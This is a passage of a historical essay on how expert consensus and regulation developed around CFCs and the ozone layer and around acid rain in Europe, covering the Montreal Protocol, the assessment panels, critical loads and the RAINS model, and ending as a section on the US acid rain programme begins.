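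Scientists agreed on more than the headline percentages showed. Robert Watson, the NASA chemist who organised the main international assessments, recalled in Grundmann (2015), *Interview with Robert Watson*, that every model showed chlorine reducing ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. The models differed over what happened lower down, where an increase in ozone might offset the loss. Other evidence supported the basic mechanism. Measurements confirmed that CFCs were long-lived, and the atmospheric chemist Jim Anderson detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

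The low estimates of the early 1980s, which put ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, also depended on assumptions about the market for CFCs. Production had levelled off, so modellers commonly assumed that emissions would stay constant. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues show in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that emissions were roughly flat from 1975 to 1984, then rose rapidly until 1987 as producers found new customers in electronics and aerospace. At 3 per cent growth a year, emissions would double in about 23 years.

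### The aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention

In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential spray cans. This was the first binding US rule on CFCs, and the National Academy of Sciences' most recent estimate of ozone loss still spanned a tenfold range. In September 1976 the academy had endorsed the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, but it did not recommend an immediate ban. It said only that selective regulation was almost certain to become necessary at some time. The day after the academy released its report, the *New York Times* reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

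The ban cost so little that the government did not need to know whether the eventual ozone loss would be 2 per cent or 20. Spray cans could use other propellants or be replaced by pumps and roll-ons, and many consumers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry in 1975 and advertised against CFC products. Almost every American company had switched by the time of the ban. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress had deliberately started with uses for which substitutes existed and postponed harder ones, such as refrigeration.

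Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays, but Britain and France did not. British officials had their own estimate, an 8 per cent loss of ozone over a century, which they did not consider alarming. Hans Kornberg, who chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, said that ten more years of emissions would at worst increase ultraviolet exposure by about as much as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. Britain and the countries that restricted sprays disagreed less about the chemistry than about how much ultraviolet light was worth worrying about and how long a government could safely wait.

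As the academy's estimates fell, the case for further rules weakened. Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first head of the EPA, called the ozone theory highly controversial, and the agency shelved its plans to regulate the remaining uses. Some well-informed people began to doubt that the aerosol ban had been necessary. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first detected CFCs in the atmosphere, wrote in 1984 that politicians might never have legislated in 1975 if they had known what chemists had since learned.

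Governments showed the same doubts in international negotiations. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on any chemical. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances thought capable of altering the ozone layer. An accompanying resolution encouraged work on a stricter agreement, but delegates would call damage from CFCs only a "possibility".

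### One assessment instead of six

By 1980 Watson had counted six or seven recent assessments of the ozone question, from the European Community, NASA, the academy, two United Nations bodies and the British government. They agreed on much, but industry and other readers focused on the differences. A government that disliked one report could also cite another, especially its own. Watson therefore set out to replace them with a single international document.

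Watson needed NASA's money but did not want the result to look American. Adrian Tuck, a British government scientist, said he could not take part in a NASA programme but could join one run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), so Watson asked the WMO to sponsor the work. A first joint report appeared in 1981. For the next one, Watson added the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission, the German research ministry and others as sponsors. The sponsors could suggest authors and reviewers but did not choose them, and they could not review or censor the text.

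The result was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes with nearly 1,100 pages of text. Watson thought the meetings mattered as much as the document, because some disagreements almost disappeared once people had to examine the same data together. Where disagreement remained, he wanted the report to describe both views and show governments which had majority support.

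Watson also refused for years to say in public whether governments should regulate CFCs, because he thought taking a position would compromise his role as chair. When a senator pressed him at a 1985 hearing, he recommended at least a global freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent. He later acknowledged that this answer involved politics as well as science.

Benedick, who led the American delegation from 1985, thought that governments whose opening positions seemed irreconcilable could not reach agreement without shared data and analysis. The assessment gave negotiators a common starting point, though not a single forecast. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, modellers compared their models' predictions under several proposed limits on CFCs. They increasingly agreed that continued emissions could cause significant ozone losses. Rowlands reports speculation at the time that this growing agreement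 helped soften the European Community's opposition to controls, and a British official he interviewed gave the same explanation.

### The ozone hole and its rival explanations

On 16 May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone levels over their Halley Bay station in Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent below those of the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. American satellites had missed it because their software rejected readings far outside the expected range. When NASA scientists reprocessed the data, they found the same springtime loss, a hole roughly the size of the continent.

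Farman confidently blamed CFCs, although he had no proof. Other scientists proposed two rival explanations, and each theory predicted something different about the air inside the ozone hole.

- **Chlorine chemistry.** Chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, perhaps with the help of reactions on icy cloud particles in the very cold polar air. The hole should then contain unusually large amounts of chlorine monoxide.
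- **Air movements.** Winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below, so that ozone was being displaced rather than destroyed. The hole should then contain other gases typical of the lower atmosphere.
- **The solar cycle.** A peak in solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. The hole should then be rich in nitrogen oxides and should shrink as the Sun grew quieter.

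In August 1986 a team of 13 American scientists travelled to Antarctica to take measurements from the ground. Their results effectively ruled out the solar theory. The results also favoured the chlorine theory over the air-movement theory, but not decisively, and supporters of both kept their views.

The decisive test was a series of research flights in August and September 1987. About 150 people gathered at Punta Arenas in southern Chile to fly instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole aboard a DC-8 airliner and a converted U-2 spy plane. They found that chlorine monoxide rose sharply where ozone fell. One of the clearest sets of readings came from a flight on 16 September, the day diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol.

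### What negotiators knew on 16 September 1987

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol that day. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Halons release bromine, which destroys ozone in a similar way. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply.

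The delegates did not yet have the results from Punta Arenas. The organisers of that work announced preliminary findings about two weeks later. Benedick recalls that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a slight fall at ground level. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

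Rowlands, more confidently, interprets the WMO's 1986 publication of the assessment as evidence of substantial agreement that damage had already occurred. This is hard to reconcile with Benedick's description, or with Watson's recollection that scientists argued fiercely for years over whether the global record showed any depletion. The 1987 consensus is better described as agreement about what would happen if emissions kept growing. Scientists broadly accepted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they had not shown that it had done so anywhere.

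The ozone hole's role in the negotiations is also uncertain. Watson advised American officials to form their position as if there were no hole. If governments had justified the treaty by blaming the hole on chlorine, and evidence from the flights had then suggested that the weather was responsible, the agreement could have collapsed. He still believed that the hole strongly affected European governments, which he had shown vivid satellite images of it. He called this a personal deduction, and it may well be right, but the official American case for the treaty did not depend on the hole.

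Politicians were not responding to widespread public alarm either. Pielke cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's reversal

Watson had another investigation under way when the treaty was signed. In 1986 the NASA scientist Donald Heath had told Congress that satellites showed ozone falling worldwide at an inexplicably high rate. To check this, NASA set up the Ozone Trends Panel that October, with more than 100 scientists from ten countries. They reanalysed records from satellite and ground instruments, which had drifted over the years and often disagreed. Rowland pressed his colleagues to examine each latitude and season separately, because a global annual average could hide a loss that occurred mainly in northern winters.

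On 15 March 1988, the panel announced that ozone had declined by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986 over a band that included North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. It also concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole. A few scientists, among them S. Fred Singer, continued to dispute the link, but Watson thought that 99.9 per cent of researchers no longer doubted the cause of the hole.

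The findings also showed that all the earlier models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. These reactions convert chlorine from harmless forms into forms that attack ozone. The academy's estimates had narrowed between 1976 and 1984 without becoming more accurate about the poles, because every version omitted these reactions.

On 4 March, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who wanted the company to stop making CFCs that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. It had supported a limit on the growth of emissions since 1986 but had not previously accepted that CFCs had to be eliminated.

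### A treaty built to be revised

The limits signed in Montreal were too weak, and scientists could soon show by how much. The natural concentration of chlorine in the stratosphere is about 0.6 parts per billion. The Antarctic hole had appeared only after chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, and by the late 1980s it had reached 3 and was still rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent. Scientists meeting in The Hague in October 1988 concluded that countries would have to cut emissions of the controlled CFCs by at least 85 per cent and deal with other chlorine compounds too.

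The Protocol required its members to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts. Members could speed up cuts in a chemical already listed through an "adjustment", which bound every member without further ratification, but adding a chemical required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, organised four panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two later merged. The panels accepted only qualified experts and published their findings without political censorship. Benedick describes the arrangement as a process for narrowing uncertainty and adjusting the measures accordingly.

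The members of the Montreal Protocol soon tightened it. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end production of CFCs and halons in industrial countries by 2000, and added carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform to the list of controlled chemicals. They also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. They also added the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many companies were using as substitutes for CFCs because they do less damage to ozone.

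### How the technology panel settled disputes about substitutes

Producers had long said that substitutes for many uses did not exist, were unsafe or would cost too much. Officials could not easily check these claims because companies held the relevant knowledge. Shortly before the treaty, the EPA asked a small group of experts from five countries to examine the problem. Andersen and colleagues report that the group expected new chemicals to cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. Capturing and recycling the existing gases would cost less than the new chemicals.

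Such a price increase would have mattered little to many buyers. A household refrigerator that held 200 grams of CFC contained at most 35 cents' worth, which would cost at most $1.75 at five times the price. The larger expenses were redesigning compressors, testing for toxicity and replacing equipment early, so resolving disputes about feasibility required engineers as well as economists.

The technology panel drew its members largely from companies and military organisations that used CFCs. Tolba favoured experts whose employers had promised to phase them out. An electronics engineer who had cleaned circuit boards without CFCs could explain how, what it had cost and which problems remained, which was better evidence than a producer's general statement that nothing else would work. The solutions the panel could draw on included a circuit-board solvent that AT&T developed with a Florida citrus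 grower. In 1989 the panel concluded that countries could cut their use of the five main CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, which gave the London negotiators a technical basis for a complete phase-out.

The outcome suggests that choosing members this way did not make the panel too optimistic, although companies committed to a phase-out had reason to believe it would succeed. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, countries had phased out 99 per cent of the controlled substances. About 85 per cent of former uses had moved to entirely different technologies, better containment or doing without, and only about 15 per cent to other fluorinated chemicals. Producers had at first looked mainly for close chemical relatives of CFCs, so a panel of producers alone might well have missed most of the eventual solutions.

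### Did substitutes matter more than science?

Some people attribute the treaty to commercial interest. DuPont identified HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant, as a possible CFC replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the Protocol, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a market for a billion pounds of product. Such a company could gain from a ban on an old, cheap chemical that its competitors also made, and Pielke finds it "no wonder" that DuPont supported regulation.

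The dates do not fit this explanation very well. DuPont held its patent in 1980 but opposed controls for another six years. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Watson recalls that the industry stopped this research in the early 1980s because the models showed little depletion and governments had lost interest in new rules. He thought the pause had caused a delay of up to a decade. If the profits from substitutes had been enough to drive the policy, DuPont would have had reason to continue the research. Its interest in substitutes depended on whether it expected regulation, which depended partly on the science. The events of March 1988 show the same dependence, since the company's patents did not become more valuable between the 4th and the 24th. DuPont also did not represent the whole industry, as the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until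 the end of the negotiations.

Industry probably had more influence on what happened next. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies held "technological power" because governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves and had to rely on firms to tell them what was feasible. He does not deny that new scientific findings mattered, but argues that they could not by themselves determine how fast each use of CFCs would end or what would replace it.

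The dispute over HCFCs supports him. The 1987 treaty left them out, so producers rushed to expand output, even though scientists warned as early as 1988 that these chemicals might prove unacceptable too. DuPont invested in both HCFCs and chlorine-free HFCs, while the British company ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. American and European governments then disagreed about how quickly to restrict HCFCs, largely in line with their own manufacturers' strategies.

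Regulation also changed what companies knew. After the signing, 13 producers began to pool their toxicity tests, and DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont promised to start by the end of 1990. Karen Litfin, whose history of the negotiations Pielke quotes, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody would develop substitutes without regulation, and many people would not support regulation without the promise of substitutes. The American aerosol ban helped to solve this problem because it began with products that already had alternatives.

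### Recovery since the treaty

The panels now forecast recovery. In the 2022 assessment, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries keep to current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. That assessment is the latest published in full. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next full report, whose executive summary is already out.

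Recent observations fit a slow recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Weather in the polar stratosphere makes the hole vary from year to year, so the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals is steadier evidence. Their level over Antarctica has declined by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

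The remaining threat comes partly from an exemption in the treaty. As Reimann (2026) explains, the Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Its drafters had assumed that almost none would escape. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* projects that 3.6 per cent of production will leak, seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent. Without further measures, this leakage could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

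### The four questions in 1978, 1987 and 1992

| Question | 1978 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Widely accepted as plausible in the United States; doubted in Britain and elsewhere | Broad agreement that growing emissions would deplete ozone; no agreed loss outside Antarctica | Agreed, with measured losses well beyond Antarctica |
| What causes it? | Chlorine mechanism supported by laboratory work and early measurements | Mechanism broadly accepted; cause of the Antarctic hole disputed | Agreed that CFCs and halons were the main cause, including of the hole |
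| How large is it? | Eventual loss of 2 to 20 per cent | Estimates still changing; no model had predicted the hole | Larger than earlier models had predicted; future Arctic losses uncertain |
| What would a remedy cost? | Little for spray cans; unknown for most other uses | Early estimates of substitute prices; many producers and governments still pessimistic | Phase-out judged feasible; substitutes on sale for many uses |

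Governments adopted both the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol before experts agreed on the size of the hazard. The two rules had different effects on what experts later agreed about. The 1978 ban did not lead to steadily growing consensus. Estimates of the damage more than doubled the next year and then fell for five years, for reasons unrelated to the ban.

The Protocol did not produce the agreement on cause either, at least not directly. NASA set up the Trends Panel, and the aircraft began flying from Chile, before anyone signed the treaty. Those projects would probably have implicated CFCs even if the Montreal talks had failed. The treaty's clearest effect was on the fourth question. It gave companies a reason to develop and test substitutes, and a panel of people who had used the substitutes could then tell governments what they cost.

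## Acid rain in Europe, 1968 to 1999

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released. But sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, falls back to earth within days, wherever the wind has carried it. One country can therefore damage another's lakes while its own are barely harmed.

Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls with rain and snow. In most soils, calcium from weathering rock neutralises the acid. Thin soils over hard rock, common in southern Norway and Sweden, contain little calcium. When it runs short, the water draining from these soils becomes acidic and carries dissolved aluminium, which is toxic to fish.

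### Odén's claim

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the nations of Europe were waging an "insidious chemical warfare" on one another. He published the detailed evidence in 1968, much of it from a network of rain-sampling stations that grew out of a Swedish project on how the atmosphere fertilises crops. Rain over Europe had become much more acidic since the 1950s, as had Scandinavian rivers and lakes, and Odén blamed rising sulphur emissions, many of them from abroad.

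Most of these ideas were old. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces the term "acid rain" to the English chemist Robert Angus Smith in 1872. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Eville Gorham worked out much of the chemistry in England and Canada, but his work met what he called a "thundering silence". Odén had measurements from many countries and took them to the public.

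Within weeks, the Swedish government raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich Western countries. Delegates replied that sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance and that taller chimneys would fix it. They agreed to investigate further only after Göran Persson, the Swedish delegate, reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents.

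### Measuring who pollutes whom

Eleven countries joined the OECD's measurement programme, which ran from 1972 and reported in 1977. Researchers estimated how much sulphur each part of Western Europe emitted. They then used weather records to calculate where the air had carried it and how much had fallen on the way, and checked the results against samples from ground stations and aircraft. The resulting tables, which became known as "blame matrices", showed how much of the sulphur landing in each country came from each of the others.

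The researchers concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. They estimated that about 25 per cent of the sulphur deposited in Norway in 1974 came from Britain. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of parliamentary debates, the British environment minister Denis Howell said this estimate had "very wide margins of error". He added that the OECD had not studied the effects of the sulphur after it landed. But he did not deny that it crossed the North Sea, and he said Britain would take part in further studies.

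Those studies became a permanent programme, EMEP, in 1977. Each country ran its own stations using common methods, and centres in Oslo and Moscow modelled the movement of pollution. A government that rejected the results now had to dispute measurements its own scientists had helped to make. By 1988 British officials were using such estimates in confidential advice to ministers, including a forecast that Britain's share of the sulphur falling on Norway would rise to 20 per cent as other countries cut their emissions.

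### A treaty without cuts

Cold War diplomacy did much to produce the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, signed in Geneva in November 1979. The Soviet Union had proposed environmental cooperation as a safe subject for talks between East and West, and Norway and Sweden suggested air pollution. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) quotes a Swedish negotiator who recalled that most governments on both sides made sure the obligations would be "undemanding".

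The *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1983) requires members only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". It contains no figures for cuts and, according to a footnote, no rule on liability for damage.

The articles on research are much more specific. Members agreed to exchange emissions data for sulphur dioxide, to develop EMEP, and to publish and periodically review the models behind the estimates. They also created an Executive Body of government representatives that had to meet at least once a year. In 1984 a separate protocol gave EMEP secure funding, a year before any protocol limited emissions.

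### The alarm over forests

By 1980 the evidence on lakes was strong. An eight-year Norwegian programme had concluded that sulphur from abroad was acidifying southern Norway's rivers and lakes and had killed large numbers of salmon and trout. The same researchers looked for damage to forest growth and found none.

That year the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that Europe's forests were in serious danger. In long-running experiments in the Solling hills, he had found that sulphur deposition was changing the soil and releasing aluminium, which can poison tree roots. Newspapers published many photographs of dead trees, many taken in the "Black Triangle", where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned sulphurous brown coal. West Germany, which had resisted binding cuts in the 1970s, became one of their strongest supporters, and several other governments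 followed.

The general collapse of forests that many Germans feared did not happen. Grennfelt and colleagues, who include several veterans of the research, call the alarms "often exaggerated". Surveys did find thinning crowns and other damage, and whole forests died in the Black Triangle, but elsewhere in Europe researchers struggled to show that acid deposition was the main cause, let alone the only one. France's parliamentary technology office had warned at the time that the damage could have other causes, but still recommended cutting emissions quickly without waiting for the research. According to EPTA's *Long-range forms of air pollution and acid rain*, later results justified the office's caution about the cause.

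Damage to forests was harder to diagnose than damage to lakes. Janetos, who worked on the American acid rain programme, gives two reasons in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*. Researchers had long records of rain and water chemistry at a few well-studied sites, but nothing comparable for forest dieback. The symptoms in trees could also have had causes other than air pollution, whereas an acid lake without fish had few other likely explanations.

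Sulphur was a real hazard because it damaged lakes, but German policy changed because of the argument about forests, which was weaker than the argument about lakes. The policy turned out well partly by luck. In 1984, British government scientists thought vehicle exhaust was the most likely major cause of the forest dieback. If they were right, a government that cared only about trees would have spent its money on the wrong pollutant. Cutting sulphur was worthwhile because it also helped lakes and, as large studies of fine particles indicated by about 2000, human lungs. The case should therefore count as evidence for controlling sulphur, but not as a successful prediction about forests.

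### A flat cut of 30 per cent

Governments that wanted action formed a "30 per cent club", and in July 1985 the Helsinki Protocol made the club's target a treaty obligation. The protocol required each member to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

Nobody had derived that figure from what lakes or forests could tolerate. Britain and the United States rightly objected that it had no scientific justification. A flat percentage ignores whether the pollution lands on limestone or granite, and whether a country has just made large cuts or none. The figure's advantage was that governments could agree on it without first settling how much damage each of them did.

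Some signatories had other motives. Hov and Grennfelt report that the Soviet bloc at first opposed the 30 per cent cut, then backed it when Moscow saw a chance to divide NATO during the dispute over American missiles in Germany. Bedřich Moldan, a Czech scientist, recalls in Grennfelt's *Acid Rain* (2018) that Czechoslovakia signed although it plainly could not achieve the cut.

Britain refused to sign the protocol, although its government already aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s. Ministers complained (Hansard, 1985) that the protocol ignored Britain's large reductions before 1980, and that guaranteeing the cut by 1993 would cost too much. The two sides disagreed about whether to make the cut about six years earlier and who would pay for that, as well as about the science.

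### Why Britain resisted and then changed its mind

British scientists and politicians did not accept the Norwegian findings on fish. When researchers presented them in 1980 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, a senior member replied that "every important result obtained by a non-British scientist" needed confirmation.

A more serious objection was that even if acid had killed the fish, cutting emissions might not bring them back, because their survival also depended on calcium and other features of each lake. Scrubbers, which wash sulphur from a power station's flue gas, cost £135 million to £160 million for a large station. The environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told Parliament there was "no conclusive evidence" that fitting them would solve the problem.

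Ministers also benefited from the confusion between lakes and forests, because the weak evidence on forests made the whole case for reducing emissions look weaker than it was. On 22 May 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told Parliament that the link between power stations and the damage blamed on acid rain "is uncertain", and cited evidence about forests (Hansard, 1984). Three days later Nicholson, her chief scientific adviser, sent her *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (1984), a briefing for a seminar on the subject. Nicholson expected her to come away thinking that the lake problem was "fairly well understood", that reducing emissions was the long-term solution, and that forest dieback was "complex and poorly understood".

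Walter Marshall, chairman of the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board, proposed the Surface Waters Acidification Programme in 1983 to settle the question of the lakes. In *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991), the Royal Society's treasurer at the time recalls that Marshall thought critics would distrust anything his own scientists produced, however good it was. The electricity and coal boards therefore gave £5 million over five years and left control to the Royal Society and its counterparts in Norway and Sweden. Kehoe's laboratory had also depended on the industry it studied, but the programme's sponsors gave up any say once they had agreed its aims and size.

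The academies asked what determines whether fish survive in a lake, whether acid deposition was changing those conditions, and what a given cut in sulphur would achieve. One team examined lake mud, which builds up in layers and preserves the remains of algae sensitive to acidity. Researchers could use these layers to date when a lake turned acid and so test rival explanations. For instance, if changes in land use were the cause, a lake whose surroundings had stayed the same should not have acidified.

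The programme added detail but did not change the main Norwegian conclusions. After it ended in 1990, a British minister acknowledged a "direct link" between acid deposition and damage to wildlife in sensitive parts of Britain and Scandinavia (Hansard, *Surface water acidification*).

British policy had started to change before then. In September 1986 the government approved scrubbers for three large power stations, although it expected them to reduce the sulphur falling on Scandinavia by only 1 or 2 per cent. In June 1988 Nicholas Ridley, the environment secretary, urged Thatcher to accept much larger cuts under a proposed European Community directive. He gave several reasons in his letter, which is in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Acid Rain* (1988).

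- The scientific case had "hardened". Researchers had found more damage than expected in Wales, Cumbria, the Pennines and the Scottish uplands, and about 80 per cent of the sulphur falling on Britain was its own.
- Sensitive soils were receiving about twice as much sulphur as they could tolerate in the long run.
- The cost would add no more than about half a per cent to electricity prices.
- The government was about to privatise the electricity industry, and investors would pay less for it if they could not tell what pollution rules to expect.

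Britain was also the only member state still rejecting the directive's targets for sulphur dioxide. A junior energy minister doubted that the extra cuts were worth about £1 billion, but Britain eventually accepted a 60 per cent reduction by 2003. The research clearly mattered to Ridley, especially the finding that Britain was damaging its own waters. It is hard to say how much the research would have achieved without the privatisation.

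### Critical loads

A critical load is the amount of acid deposition an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage. Experts first discussed the idea in 1982, and a Swedish official, Jan Nilsson, took it up after both industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis for emission cuts. Many scientists were sceptical, but most of them were persuaded at a series of Nordic workshops with policymakers. In 1988 the convention's Executive Body decided to base its next negotiations on critical loads.

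To calculate a critical load, researchers choose something to protect and find a chemical measure that predicts harm to it. For fish they commonly use the water's capacity to neutralise acid, and for trees the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. They then work out how much deposition would push that measure past a safe limit, given how fast the local rock releases calcium. A lake on granite has a much lower critical load than one on limestone.

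The result depends on people's choices about which species to protect and how much risk to accept, and on knowing what a lake or stream was like before the pollution. In the 1990s the Swedish government paid for a large programme to add lime to acid streams in the country's north. Many scientists objected that natural organic acids were the main cause of those streams' acidity (Laudon, Sponseller and Bishop, 2021). By then hardly anyone doubted that acid rain damaged lakes further south.

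Each country mapped its own critical loads using a shared manual, and a Dutch centre combined the maps. Governments could then see where deposition exceeded the limit and by how much.

### How RAINS divided the work

RAINS was a computer model built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. It combined each country's cost of reducing emissions, the movement of pollution between countries and the critical loads where the pollution landed. Users could look for the cheapest set of emission cuts that would meet a chosen environmental target.

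Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. Of every 1,000 tonnes emitted in A, 10 fall on the land around a certain lake. B is further away, so only 2 of every 1,000 tonnes emitted there fall on that land. The land therefore receives 1,200 tonnes a year, but the lake's critical load is 800. Preventing a tonne of emissions costs $600 in A and $300 in B.

| Plan | Cut in A | Cut in B | Sulphur reaching the lake | Cost |
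|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 1,200 tonnes | $0 |
| Flat 30 per cent | 30,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes | 840 tonnes | $27 million |
| Cheapest plan that protects the lake | 40,000 tonnes | 0 | 800 tonnes | $24 million |

Keeping one tonne off the lake would cost $60,000 at A and $150,000 at B. Each tonne of emissions costs less to prevent at B, but B would have to prevent 500 tonnes, compared with 100 at A. The flat cut costs more than the cheapest plan and still doesn't protect the lake.

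In practice, later cuts cost more than the first ones. If A's cost rose to $2,000 a tonne after the first 30,000 tonnes, keeping another tonne off the lake would cost $200,000 in A, and B would become the cheaper place to cut. A would then cut 30,000 tonnes and B 50,000, for $33 million in total. Real calculations covered many sources and ecosystems across Europe, so most countries had some cuts to make.

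The cheapest plan is not necessarily fair. In the first version of the example, A pays for everything, although B also pollutes the lake. Governments could use the model to see what each option would cost them, but they still had to negotiate who paid.

### The protocols of 1994 and 1999

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, replaced the flat percentage with a separate emissions ceiling for each country. Negotiators based these ceilings on critical loads and RAINS. The protocol's preamble commits members to take new scientific knowledge into account when they review whether their obligations are adequate.

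Nitrogen oxides were harder to fit into this scheme because they contribute to acid rain, over-fertilise soils and water, and, with other pollutants, help form ozone near the ground. Modellers therefore extended RAINS to handle several pollutants and several kinds of damage together. Negotiators used the results to set emission ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds in the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999.

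Industry groups often criticised the model's priorities. Its builders let governments and companies check the data, which made the results easier to defend, but few negotiators could have followed all the measurements and assumptions behind them.

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 80 per cent since their peak around 1980 to 1990, but the protocols were not the only cause. Oil prices changed energy policy in the 1970s, and Thatcher's wish to weaken the coal miners' union gave her government another reason to burn less coal. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only after the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

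### The four questions in 1985 and 1994

| Question | 1985 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | Broad agreement on lakes and fish; extent of the threat to forests disputed | Agreed for lakes and streams, including in Britain; fears for forests much reduced |
| What causes it? | Agreed that sulphur crosses borders; most experts blamed it for acid lakes, but Britain wanted confirmation; cause of forest dieback disputed | Agreed for sensitive lakes; several possible causes for forest damage; some naturally acid streams disputed |
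| How large is it? | Counts of damaged lakes, but no agreed safe level of deposition | Maps of critical loads across Europe, based on simplified measures of harm |
| What would a remedy cost? | Cost of scrubbers roughly known; no agreed way to divide the cuts | Estimates for each country from RAINS |

The linear model fits this history better than it fits leaded petrol or CFCs, at least for lakes. Most experts accepted the hazard and its cause before governments adopted the first binding cut, but they had not agreed on how large the hazard was. West Germany came to support cuts because of alarm about its forests, which rested on much weaker evidence.

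The convention contributed most to the later agreement on size. Its members paid for the monitoring, and they mapped critical loads because the Executive Body asked them to. The 30 per cent rule contributed less directly, by being so obviously crude that negotiators had a reason to want something better. Britain's acceptance of the evidence on lakes came instead from a research programme that its own electricity and coal industries paid for while the country was still outside the protocol.

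## Acid rain in the United States and its ten-year assessment programme

The United States did not sign the European protocol that required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur. It funded research on acid rain during the 1980s and passed its own law in 1990. American scientists already knew a good deal about acid rain when that research began, and they had measured very acidic rain in New England in the 1960s.

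*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) compares seven assessments that European and North American bodies published between 1976 and 1981. All seven concluded that acid deposition was largely man-made and travelled long distances, and most experts accepted that it damaged lakes and streams. None found enough evidence of harm to forests. The assessments disagreed mainly about whether scientists could trace the acid that fell in one place to emissions from another. The European assessments concluded that they could, but none of the North American ones did. The question mattered in Washington because the suspected sources were coal-burning power stations in the Midwest, while the damaged lakes were in New York, New England and Canada.

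### A research programme with two jobs

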